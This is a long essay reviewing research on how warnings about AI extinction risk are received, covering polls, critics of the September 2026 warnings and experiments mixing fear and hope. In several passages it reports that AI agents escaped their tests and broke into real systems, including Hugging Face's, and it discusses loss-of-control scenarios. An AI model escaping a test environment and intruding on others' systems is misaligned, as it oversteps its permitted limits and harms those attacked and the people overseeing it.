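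The event was a weak test of whether warnings sound unrealistic, because people who find the idea absurd rarely attend a talk about it. Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. There was also no control group. Forty people answered only the first survey, and anyone who left because the argument seemed ridiculous would be among them. Some of those who stayed may have raised their estimates partly because they had just spent an hour with Soares, who co-wrote the study and wanted their estimates to rise. The question also assumed that nobody would intervene, so it didn't cover the remedy, which may be the hardest part to believe.

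In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a warning to people who had not chosen to hear one. Most of their 815 American participants read neutral articles, some of which described AI in human terms, for example by saying it thinks and makes decisions. But 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

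After reading the packet, these 97 people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety testing works, and the evidence for both changes was strong. Hou and colleagues could not tell whether the packet also made them more likely to believe that humans might lose control of AI, which is the mechanism most extinction warnings rely on. The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for a speaker who wants to propose testing as a remedy, since a convincing warning can make that remedy seem less realistic.

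The Doomsday group answered surveys before and after, but had no comparison group. Some questions also differed between the two surveys, and the two versions always came in the same order, so the questions could explain part of any change. In the main experiment, human terms like "thinks" made little or no difference to readers' views. If the same is true of warnings, a speaker who worries about sounding like science fiction won't gain much by avoiding such terms.

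Even people who believe in the danger may find other dangers more pressing. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three online experiments by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about present harms, contrary to what some critics of extinction warnings had feared. Participants were still much more worried about problems like biased decisions and job losses than about catastrophe, which fits with message tests in which extinction scored lowest.

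People can believe a risk is real and still worry about it less than other risks. Someone may think AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of taking her job, and worry more about her job. She would need a reason to care about the smaller chance, rather than more evidence that it exists.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, supported him and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That weekend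 Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him. Critics raised objections under all four headings.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, told the Irish Times that predictions are guesses rather than facts, and that people's desires influence them. As evidence, she cites how widely they differ. In 2023 a group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study, 89 people, a mixture of experts and "superforecasters" with unusually good records, put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. Véliz thinks the second figure is probably closer, but that such different answers show how little anyone knows.

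Her point about ignorance is fair, but it doesn't imply a low estimate. A listener who weighted the two groups equally would estimate about 15 per cent, though this is only a rough illustration because the forecasts cover different events and dates. Even the low estimate isn't very comforting, because 0.38 per cent of eight billion people is about 30 million.

Véliz's objection counts against anyone who treats 10 per cent as a measurement, but Hubinger didn't. According to Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans*, he gave it as a personal view and called the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight, which seems about as strong an endorsement as it could get.

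Some people may also be rejecting odds that neither Hubinger nor Coxon gave. The Irish Times attached the 10 per cent to 2030, apparently by combining Hubinger's figure with Coxon's statement that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. If the risk were 10 per cent in total and the same every year, the chance by the 2030 World Cup would be about 4 per cent.

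GZERO Media, which covers international politics, called the argument for how AI would destroy the world vague. When someone pressed Coxon for specifics, he said "the classic example is, like, synthesizing a new virus", or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media accepts that AI could cause panic and even deaths, but not that it could end civilisation, and adds that no existing system is better than most people at most tasks. Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, thinks the idea of a superintelligence turning on its creators sounds like a blockbuster plot.

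The resemblance to a film proves very little, since there are also films about plagues and asteroids. The limits of current systems aren't decisive either, because Hubinger was warning about future ones. Vagueness is a more serious problem. People who warn about AI often reply that you can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves he will play. But the comparison helps only if the listener already accepts two claims that sceptics doubt: that AI will be far more capable than humans, and that it will pursue something incompatible with our survival.

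GZERO Media recommends warning people about bioweapons and cybersecurity instead, which are roughly Coxon's two examples. GZERO and Coxon agree on the kind of attack but disagree about how much harm it would do. Coxon's hacking example had already become easier to believe that summer, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests and got into real computer systems. To persuade a critic like GZERO, a speaker would have to explain why such attacks might kill everyone rather than a large number of people, which Coxon's short answer doesn't do. The Zurich experiments suggest that a speaker could explain this without making the nearer threats seem trivial.

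Proposed remedies can sound unrealistic too. President Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States might lose its lead over China. GZERO Media sees little prospect of regulation while both governments are trying to win. *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, points out that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down together could look like collusion and break American competition law. Hubinger himself has doubts about a technical remedy. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it act as people intend) and isn't clearly on track to have one.

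Coxon was more hopeful than his critics about coordination. In the thread quoted by The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he said that warning shots, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into the company Hugging Face's systems that summer, had made agreements between American companies more viable. He was less confident about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

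American companies could perhaps reach an agreement among themselves fairly quickly, but Chinese companies might then catch up, and the agreement might be illegal unless the government allowed it. A global agreement would deal with both problems if governments signed it and kept to it, but Karl and the man in the lecture hall find that hard to imagine. GZERO Media's own proposal is an independent international body resembling a central bank for AI. That seems no easier to achieve, and GZERO Media admits that Trump and China stand in the way.

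Almost all of these critics suspected that the warnings served the industry. GZERO Media points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending vast amounts on data centres. A product that sounds all-powerful might attract investors, and a slower pace might suit companies that were struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough.

Coxon had said in his posts that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also explained that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is good evidence about Coxon's motives, but not about those of Amodei, who still runs the company. Coxon also claimed that many executives sound calmer in public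 than in private. Outsiders can't check this, but if true, it would be evidence against the idea that executives are exaggerating. Kommersant reports that Altman had ruled out a share sale in 2026 because of safety concerns, which makes it less likely that he was trying to profit from public fear, at least in the short run.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes an argument that these replies don't answer. He thinks a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because people will assume that a technology that could wipe out civilisation can handle their emails. If he's right, it doesn't matter much whether Coxon owned any shares. But a warning that helps the industry can still be true, just as doctors can be right about how bad a disease is even when a drug company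 benefits from their warnings.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks the coverage in September rested on the assumption that the people who build AI must know best, although Coxon was a junior researcher. In his view, the industry has for years promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. He says people should object to this framing rather than to the numbers.

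This is a doubt about the speaker's competence more than his motives, so the last heading should probably cover the speaker in general. The doubt is reasonable because knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at predicting what will happen to humanity. But it applies equally to people in the industry who say everything will be fine, so it gives listeners no reason to think the danger is small.

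### What the public believed

Most Americans seemed to find the danger believable. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. These groups total 63 per cent, but only 48 per cent of the sample favoured a pause in development, so at least 15 per cent must have seen a moderate risk or worse without favouring a pause. Some of them may have doubted that a pause would work, while others may have thought that the benefits of AI outweighed a moderate risk.

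A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults a few days later asked about slowing down instead. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55 per cent thought this would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad one. Thirty-nine per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, but with a sample this size the increase could easily be chance. The warnings reached an enormous number of people, but many may already have been worried. Only 11 per cent saw AI's effect as positive, so if the warnings were also advertising, they don't seem to have won over the general public, though investors may have reacted differently.

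Politics seems to affect how seriously people take the danger. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. This gap is hard to explain by some people being moved by fear and others by hope, because liberals probably didn't become that much more fearful by temperament in three years. Liberals and conservatives may instead trust different people. The Politico poll showed less of a divide, with 17 per cent on both the left and the right choosing "almost certainly".

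People also still had hopes for AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that found more pessimism than optimism. Americans still thought that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it completely, but they tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly on their own.

This complicates Amodei's claim that most people now find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive. People seem willing to believe that AI could help to cure diseases, but they don't trust the companies that promise it. Outside inspectors would probably do more for a company's credibility than a more detailed description of the cures, because people already accept that AI could help to find them.

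### Who finds hope unrealistic

None of these studies sorted people by whether fear or hope motivates them, so none tests the premise directly. The closest evidence comes from the climate experiment, in which people who distrusted the government were frightened by the dark future and argued with the bright one. Fear-motivated people may distrust governments more than others, but nobody has shown this. Until someone does, the simplest explanation is that people find a hopeful message unrealistic when they don't believe in the remedy or don't trust the speaker.

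The premise may even pick out the wrong group, because an implausible hopeful ending could do more damage among the hope-motivated listeners it was meant for. By definition, they act because a good outcome seems reachable, so a listener who thinks the treaty is a fantasy loses her main reason to act. A fear-motivated listener who thinks the same still wants to avert the danger and may look for something else to try.

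Coxon's case also shows that a person can be afraid and still believe in a remedy. He was alarmed enough to give up his job and his shares, yet he thought American companies could realistically agree to slow down. GZERO Media told its readers to keep saving for retirement but saw little hope of regulation.

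## Experiments that put fear and hope in one message

The fourth premise of the two-audience argument holds that a message combining danger and hope loses the effect of each. Campaigners are mostly told the opposite. *Affect and emotions as drivers of climate change perception and action*, a research review that the Climate Advocacy Lab summarises for them, warns that fear without hope may be counterproductive and recommends pairing the threat with feasible solutions. There is little evidence for either view. To compare them, an experiment needs four groups, which receive the danger message, the hope message, both or neither. Few experiments have all four, and apparently only one of those is about AI.

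### Roniger's three articles

Johanna Roniger ran the experiment with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three articles, which she wrote herself to keep them comparable. All three described the danger, but the hope article also covered promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. If the groups were equal, each had about 300 people.

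Readers rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised their ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Nine per cent of those who read the fear article chose the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, which would be about 27 people and 6 people. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. Adding hope to the message therefore seems to have weakened the effect of fear on perceived risk without eliminating it.

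Fear seemed to explain most of this, since readers who felt more afraid also saw more risk. But readers found the fear article less credible, which weakened its effect. The third premise leads us to expect the opposite, that hope would sound unrealistic. Adding hope to a warning may make it less frightening but more believable.

Roniger asked whether a federal agency should oversee AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles, including the mixed one, increased support for such an agency compared with the control group. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the three could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that hope is the better way to win support for regulation.

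Hopeful feelings don't seem to explain the hope article's small lead either. Its readers thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible. Frightened readers supported regulation more, whichever article they read. These results fit the idea that people want both a reason to worry and a remedy they can believe in, and that one article can provide both.

What the hope is about also matters. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. Roniger's hope article described ways of reducing the danger, while these messages described good things that AI might do. If a speaker combined a warning with this second kind of hope,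 the two might well work against each other.

The fear article increased support most for the proposal to pause some AI development for six months. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support a pause, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to. If, for example, the fear in an article added ten points of support and the hope took away four, an article with both would add six. A speaker who wants a pause would probably do better to keep the hopeful part short, or to make it about the pause itself.

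The last of Roniger's four outcomes is the best evidence for the premise, and also the closest to action. She asked how likely people were to look for more information about AI risk, or start a conversation about it, in the next six months. The fear article and the hope article each increased these intentions slightly compared with the control group, but she reports no such increase for the mixed article.

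Still, this doesn't show that the mixed article did worse than the other two. With 300 people in each group, an increase of 0.18 standard deviations would be statistically significant and one of 0.14 would not, although the two are nearly the same. Roniger also found that people who felt more of either emotion were more likely to say they would follow up. If so, an article that produced some of both should have helped.

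The results about feelings need particular caution because Roniger could assign people an article but couldn't control how it made them feel. Someone who already worried about AI might be more frightened by the article and also more likely to want regulation, even if the fear she felt that day didn't affect her views on regulation.

Each tone also had only one article, and the hope article may have been better written or had a more convincing example. When a reader raised this problem, Roniger agreed that the articles must have differed in other ways, which was why she had asked people how they felt. She also acknowledged that this was her first study of this kind, that she had one summer for it, and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. If someone makes twenty independent comparisons and nothing has any effect, about one will still look significant.

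Roniger copied some of her questions from polls in 2023, when far fewer liberals worried about AI ending humanity than do now. People might learn nothing new today from an article that startled them then. She hoped that others would check her findings, especially by studying Republicans, who she said already saw more risk but were less supportive of regulation. Nobody seems to have repeated her experiment in 2025 or 2026.

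### Endings, videos and letters about the climate

Troy's climate experiment, from the previous section, is the closest to a replication on another subject. It had the same four groups, and there too a message that combined a dark future with a bright one still caused fear.

Other researchers have kept a climate warning the same and changed only how it ends. In the first of three American experiments published in 2020, 200 people read a text with an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. In the second, 449 people watched a video in which only the last six seconds differed, then read the closing parts of the same text. Even the pessimistic ending left open that things could be turned around, so both versions contained danger and at least a little hope.

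The pessimistic ending felt more intense, and people who got it saw climate change as a greater risk. On a scale from 0 to 7, the difference was 0.46 in the first experiment and 0.39 in the second, about a quarter of a standard deviation each time. The first result narrowly missed statistical significance.

A hopeful ending therefore seems to leave the audience somewhat less alarmed. Part of that drop may be reasonable, since hearing that people can still deal with climate change is some reason to think it less dangerous. Without a group that saw no appeal, we can't tell how much of the warning's effect remained.

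The third experiment, with 1,115 people, added a fatalistic ending in which it was too late to turn things around. Participants' belief that their own actions influenced climate change hardly differed between the three endings. The optimistic ending didn't seem to do much to raise people's sense of efficacy, and the fatalistic one didn't seem to do much to lower it. The fatalistic ending may have been too mild a test, because people rated its tone as only slightly more negative than that of the pessimistic ending (2.98 against 3.36, with 4.52 for the optimistic ending).

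Bleak endings did not change people's average belief that their behaviour matters. The researchers still concluded that bleak endings strengthen this belief, because those endings felt more intense and people who found the appeal more intense believed more in their own influence. If bleak endings did strengthen the belief through intensity, something else about them must have weakened it by about the same amount. A simpler explanation for the link between intensity and belief is that people who already care about the climate both feel more when they read about it and believe that their behaviour matters.

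Ettinger, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *Climate of hope or doom and gloom?*, used separate videos for hope and fear. According to Grist, the hopeful video's message was roughly "Humanity can stop climate change and create a better world for all!", and the fearful one's was "Unless we take major action, humanity is doomed." Neither made people more willing to act. The study had no mixed video, but if neither message gets people to act on its own, an experiment can't show that combining them weakens their effect.

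Ettinger thinks the argument about hope and fear may be overblown, because nobody should expect a single piece of content to influence people dramatically. The second slogan is also not purely frightening, since "unless" implies a way out.

The same difficulty appears with floods, which people can prepare for at home without waiting for a government. Guérin (2024), in *The Role of Emotional Appeals in Risk Communication*, compared a frightening, a hopeful and a neutral message about flood preparation. Neither emotional message increased people's intention to prepare, and the hopeful one seemed to reduce it. People also found the frightening message less acceptable than the other two. This result and the low credibility of Roniger's fear article suggest that adding hope to a warning could make people less inclined to reject it, even if hope doesn't motivate them directly. Guérin didn't include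 a mixed message to test this.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), recruited American parents whose youngest child was 15 or younger. Every parent received two accounts of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. The control group read dry policy summaries. A second group read the same content in a letter that an AI model had written in the voice of someone living in 2050. For the third group, the letter seemed to come from the parent's own child and used the child's name, age and location.

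The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, but did not detectably change their support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, the two kinds of letter changed support by −0.01 and −0.05. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letter readers were three or four percentage points more likely to do so, though that difference could be due to chance. Whether the letter came from their own child or a stranger made no clear difference.

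Powdthavee and colleagues then compared what parents thought of the two futures, using an analysis they had not planned in that form. Compared with the policy summaries, the letters made the good future seem better and the bad one worse. They also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues suspect that presenting contrasting outcomes side by side makes the good one seem harder to achieve.

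If Powdthavee and colleagues are right, this would be a new argument for the fourth premise, because the danger in a mixed message would make the hope less believable even if people's feelings never cancelled out. But the control group also read about both futures, so something about the letters, and not just the contrast, must have made the letter readers more doubtful. A letter describes an ordinary day in a world that has solved the problem, and every pleasant detail gives the reader another thing to disbelieve. Some parents may also have found it artificial or unsettling to get a computer-written letter in their child's name. The study did not measure trust or discomfort. To test their suspicion, the researchers would need to give some parents a letter about the good future alone.

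The groups may also have stopped being comparable. The analysis included only parents who opened both accounts, which was 1,654 of the 2,422 who passed the other checks. If the three groups were equal in size before that step, about 82 per cent of the parents with policy summaries remained, but only 64 per cent of those with a stranger's letter and 59 per cent of those with a child's. The parents who stopped reading a letter halfway probably differ from the rest.

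Personal stories written with AI can sometimes increase support for a policy. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system to write a story about their own life under different policy futures. Compared with reading a ready-made story, this raised support for protecting satellites against cyberattacks by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. The satellite stories may have worked better than the American parents' climate stories because most people have no settled opinion about satellites, while the parents have heard about climate policy for years. People may also believe a story more when they have helped to write it. The experiment wasn't designed to separate fear from hope, but it makes it harder to attribute the parents' indifference to the format alone.

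### Whether fear or hope should come first

Because a talk takes time, the woman in the lecture hall can be terrified at half past seven and hopeful at eight, and each feeling may have done something useful by the time she goes home. The fourth premise seems to overlook this and assume that fear and hope weaken each other when someone is given both.

Robin Nabi, an American communication researcher who works mainly on health messages, calls this *emotional flow*. A message takes people through a series of feelings, and the change from one to the next helps persuade them. Fear comes first, to get their attention and make them want a way out. The message then offers one, and the fear gives way to hope, which keeps people interested in the solution instead of turning away from the threat. Witte's model also puts the threat before the response, but Nabi attributes more of the persuasion to the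 change of feeling itself. On her account, a speaker who begins with hope has no fear to relieve, and one who ends with fear leaves listeners without an answer when they most want one.

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen recommends nearly the opposite order, in a technique called *mental contrasting*. A person pictures a wish coming true in some detail, then thinks about the main obstacle. With the wish fresh in her mind, she sees the obstacle as something to overcome. If she pictures only the success, she may enjoy it as though she already had it and make less effort. Thinking only about the obstacle leaves her with nothing to aim for. In Oettingen's research, starting with the obstacle doesn't connect the two thoughts in the same way.

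Mental contrasting makes people more committed only when they expect to succeed, and less committed when they expect to fail. That can help someone choosing between careers drop a hopeless plan and try something else. It is a serious risk for a campaign against extinction, where people have no alternative to turn to.

An extinction message that follows emotional flow might go like this:

> AI companies are racing to build systems smarter than any of us, and nobody knows how to control them. If the companies succeed, everyone you love could die. But these systems need chips that only a few factories can make, so governments could stop the race. Then your children could grow old in a world with better medicine and no machine that could kill them.

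The other order uses almost the same sentences:

> Your children could grow old in a world with better medicine and no machine that could kill them. Governments could make that possible, because the dangerous systems need chips that only a few factories can make. But AI companies are racing to build systems that are smarter than any of us and that nobody knows how to control. If the companies succeed, everyone you love could die.

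Lena, who thinks a treaty would halve the danger, might respond well to either version. Karl expects governments to cheat, so the first version leaves him frightened, with a remedy he doesn't believe in. The second could be worse for him, because he pictures his children's future and then sees an obstacle that he thinks nobody will overcome. If Oettingen's condition applies here, the second version would make Lena more committed and Karl less. The speaker would then have two audiences after all, but they would differ in how likely they thought success was, not in whether hope or fear motivated them.

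Neither version includes a request for action, and adding one would make the two more alike. A speaker could end both by mentioning the senator's meeting on Thursday, so that each finishes with something the audience can do. Oettingen's exercises often include a plan after the obstacle for much the same reason.

It isn't clear how well either theory carries over to extinction. Oettingen mostly studied wishes that people chose themselves, such as passing an exam or eating better, and they could usually do something about the obstacle on their own. A listener in a lecture hall didn't choose the wish and can't overcome the obstacle alone. Emotional flow requires less of the listener, but the hopeful part still has to persuade her. Troy's combined post followed the order Nabi recommends and left readers frightened without clearly making them more hopeful.

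These experiments give little evidence about whether fear or hope should come first, because most of them used only one order. Roniger and Troy both put fear first. The experiments on endings changed the ending but left the warning in the same place. The letters are a partial exception, because Powdthavee and colleagues varied which future came first. Adjusting for order didn't change their main results, but that adjustment doesn't test whether one order works better.

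The most recent trial of a fear-first message on AI used focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, in which people used dials to register their reactions as they heard a script. The script began with problems people already knew about, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with government remedies, including safety tests and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

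In the first round, the script supported the catastrophic part by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

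These focus groups had no control group, and the script changed in other ways between rounds. For example, the new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious also didn't try putting the remedies first, so the results can't show that the order helped. They do suggest that a true story just before the frightening part can matter more than where the hopeful part goes. In the first round, people supported the remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the speaker might not have needed the most frightening part of the script to win support for those policies.

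### What a direct test would need

The premise is about what happens to two kinds of listener, so to test it properly, researchers would first need to find out which kind each person is. They would then assign people to read about the danger, the hope, both or neither. The mixed article should contain the same passages as the other two, with neutral text added to the shorter articles so that all take equally long to read. Otherwise, a mixed article of normal length would have only half as much text about the danger, and a weaker result might just mean that people had read less about it.

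Each tone would need several articles by different writers, and the mixed version should be tested with fear first and with hope first. *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (Feldman and Hart, 2015) provides a useful model for measuring the results. The study compared a message that covered only the damage from climate change with messages about the efficacy of political action, and traced the effects on political participation through hope, fear and anger separately. Researchers who measured only the total effect might miss a case in which hope helped and the loss of fear did equal harm.

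The result would give an estimate of *r*, the fraction of each effect that remains when the messages are mixed. If the danger alone moves fear-motivated listeners ten points further than no message does, and the mixed article moves them seven points further, then *r* is 0.7 for them. If the premise is right, *r* is close to zero for both groups. But for an evenly divided audience, mixing works better than either message alone as long as *r* is above one half.

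Such an experiment would have to be very large, mainly because hopeful messages have so little effect on average. Geiger and colleagues put the average effect of hopeful climate messages at only 0.08 standard deviations. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group. To detect that mixing hope with fear had halved the effect, they would need about 9,800 in each group, all of them motivated by hope. With four groups, that is about 39,000 people, not counting anyone motivated by fear.

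The fear half of the premise would take far fewer participants to test. The average effect in the large review of fear appeals was 0.29, so about 190 people in each group would be enough to detect whether mixing fear with hope eliminated the effect, and about 750 to detect whether it halved it. Roniger's groups of about 300 were large enough to detect a complete loss but not a loss of half, assuming her fear article had an effect of ordinary size.

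None of the existing experiments meets all these requirements, but they fall short in different ways:

| Experiment | What people received | Order in the mixed message | Closest measure to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Fear, hope, both or neither | Fear first | Intention to read or talk about AI risk |
| Troy | Dark future, bright future, both or handwashing | Fear first | Willingness to take climate action |
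| Climate endings | A warning with a hopeful, bleak or fatalistic ending | Warning first | Belief that one's own actions matter |
| Ettinger and colleagues | A hopeful or a frightening video | No mixed message | Willingness to change behaviour or join activism |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Two futures, as summaries or as a letter | Varied | A 50-cent donation |

Only Roniger and Troy compared a mixed message with fear alone, hope alone and neither, so they come closest to testing the premise. In both studies, the mixed message kept at least some of the effect of fear. This is fairly good evidence against the strong form of the premise, that mixing destroys both effects. The weaker form, that hope dilutes fear, is probably true for perceived risk, and Roniger's results on the pause suggest that it can be true for some policies too. Nobody really knows whether danger dilutes hope, because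 hopeful messages have had so little effect on their own.

All these experiments also tested people after a single short message, a limit that a larger sample wouldn't fix. *Fear emotion reduces reported mitigation behavior in adolescents* (Wang and Chen, 2022) instead used video clips over a two-week course to make teenagers feel fear, hope or both. Fear reduced what they reported doing about climate change. Teenagers on a school course may not be much like adults at a lecture, but two weeks is closer to how people usually hear about a catastrophe, which is from many speakers over months or years. They can therefore hear both fear and hope even if each speaker offers only one.

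## Whether a pessimistic speaker can honestly offer hope

A message that mixes fear and hope can move people to act and still be dishonest. Suppose the speaker in the lecture hall privately expects governments to reject the treaty and AI to kill everyone, but adds ten hopeful minutes because audiences seem to need them. If the woman phones her representative the next morning and later learns what the speaker really thinks, she may feel tricked.

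A speaker who thinks the odds are bad can still hope, because hope in the philosophers' sense requires only wanting an outcome and thinking it possible. He can hope for a treaty that he gives one chance in ten. The objection that he implies something he doesn't believe assumes that anyone who offers hope implies good odds. But listeners may still infer good odds. If a mechanic says he is hopeful about a customer's car, she expects to drive it again. Whether the speaker misleads anyone depends on what else he tells them.

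Say he thinks humanity has a 5 per cent chance of surviving without the treaty and a 60 per cent chance with it, and that the chance of getting the treaty is 10 per cent. Overall, that makes our chance of survival 10.5 per cent. He could end the talk in several ways:

- "I'm sure we'll be all right." This is a lie.
- "A treaty would make us twelve times as likely to survive." This is true by his own estimates, but most people would leave with far too rosy a picture.
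- "I think we'll probably fail. With a treaty we'd have better than even odds, and I'd say there's one chance in ten of getting one." This is honest, and it still describes a good outcome and a way to reach it.

The last version also gives people a reason to help. If a campaign raised the chance of a treaty from 10 per cent to 20, our overall chance would go from 10.5 per cent to 16. That is still bad, but the increase would save about 440 million lives on average. The lie might achieve less, because people who expect to be all right can become complacent.

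### Death with dignity

It is harder to see what a speaker can honestly offer if he thinks the chance of survival is close to zero. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on the online forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve AI alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

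Yudkowsky's definition of dignity made this less passive than it sounds. He measured it by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so anyone who doubles the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 2 per cent adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50 to 67. This measure was partly an emotional aid for people who found it hard to spend years raising a tiny chance slightly. It is a poor guide to how much the work matters, because the second change saves about seventeen times as many lives on average. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this, since he thought effort mattered more when the odds were nearer the middle and said he was now trying a little less hard himself.

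Much of the post was about honesty. Yudkowsky warned readers against assuming that their favourite plan would work because everyone was dead otherwise, since people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a one in five chance of being true, is planning for a world that has less than a 1 per cent chance of being real. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, adds that a false belief in good odds distorts a person's other beliefs and leads to silly decisions. Yudkowsky also rejected lying to the public to keep people calm or raise money, because if good people lie about how much hope there is, nobody will have a reason to believe them when a real chance appears.

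Yudkowsky's post was strict about truth but ended oddly. He imagined a reader asking whether it was all an April Fool's joke, answered "Why, of course!", then hinted that it wasn't and left readers to work out whether he was serious. A MIRI colleague later explained, with his approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up, and its researchers didn't all share Yudkowsky's view. About a year earlier, five of them had answered a survey, putting the chance of disaster at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Anyone who took the title as the whole institute's view would have come away too gloomy, so a speaker can mislead people about the odds by sounding too pessimistic as well as too hopeful.

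One reader of the post thought that the new goal amounted to giving up emotionally, and refused to adopt it whatever the odds. Another was in tears. A third wrote that the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment. We can't tell from forum comments how common each reaction was.

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument but disliked the phrase "dying with dignity", which to most people means that a terminally ill patient has stopped fighting. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind will probably lose if she just tries to limit the damage, so she has to work out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and play so that she can win if one of them turns up. "Hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive," Ladish writes. He thinks his advice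 leads to the same actions as Yudkowsky's but is more motivating for people like him.

Planning around a lucky card looks a lot like the comfortable assumptions that Yudkowsky warned against, and Ladish admits the risk. He answers that some unlikely things have to go right in any world where we survive, so it makes sense to work on one of them. For example, if survival requires both a treaty and a way to find secret data centres, an engineer can work on detecting the data centres even if she doubts that anyone will sign the treaty. People who have no outs should look for some rather than pretend that the nearest plan will work.

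One reader pointed out that the strategy makes sense only for a player who really is losing. If she has misjudged the game, she may throw away an ordinary chance of winning. Similarly, a campaigner who is sure that only a global ban could work might oppose a modest law that would have helped. The campaigner also knows less about her options than the card player, who knows what is in her deck.

### Hope without good odds

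An anonymous writer on LessWrong later separated three things that usually go together: thinking a plan is likely to work, feeling good about it, and putting effort into it. Two people might both work hard on a plan they give less than a 10 per cent chance, though one is proud of her colleagues for trying and the other feels frustrated and hopeless. So a speaker might be able to get a demoralised listener working again without changing the forecast.

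*The Wages of Fear*, Alison McQueen's paper on climate communication (2018), describes an injured hiker in a remote place who correctly thinks she has about a 10 per cent chance of survival. If she is hopeful, she thinks about the holiday her family will take in six months and who could cover for her at work, and she keeps looking for a way out. A despairing hiker with the same estimate may stop trying and lose even that chance.

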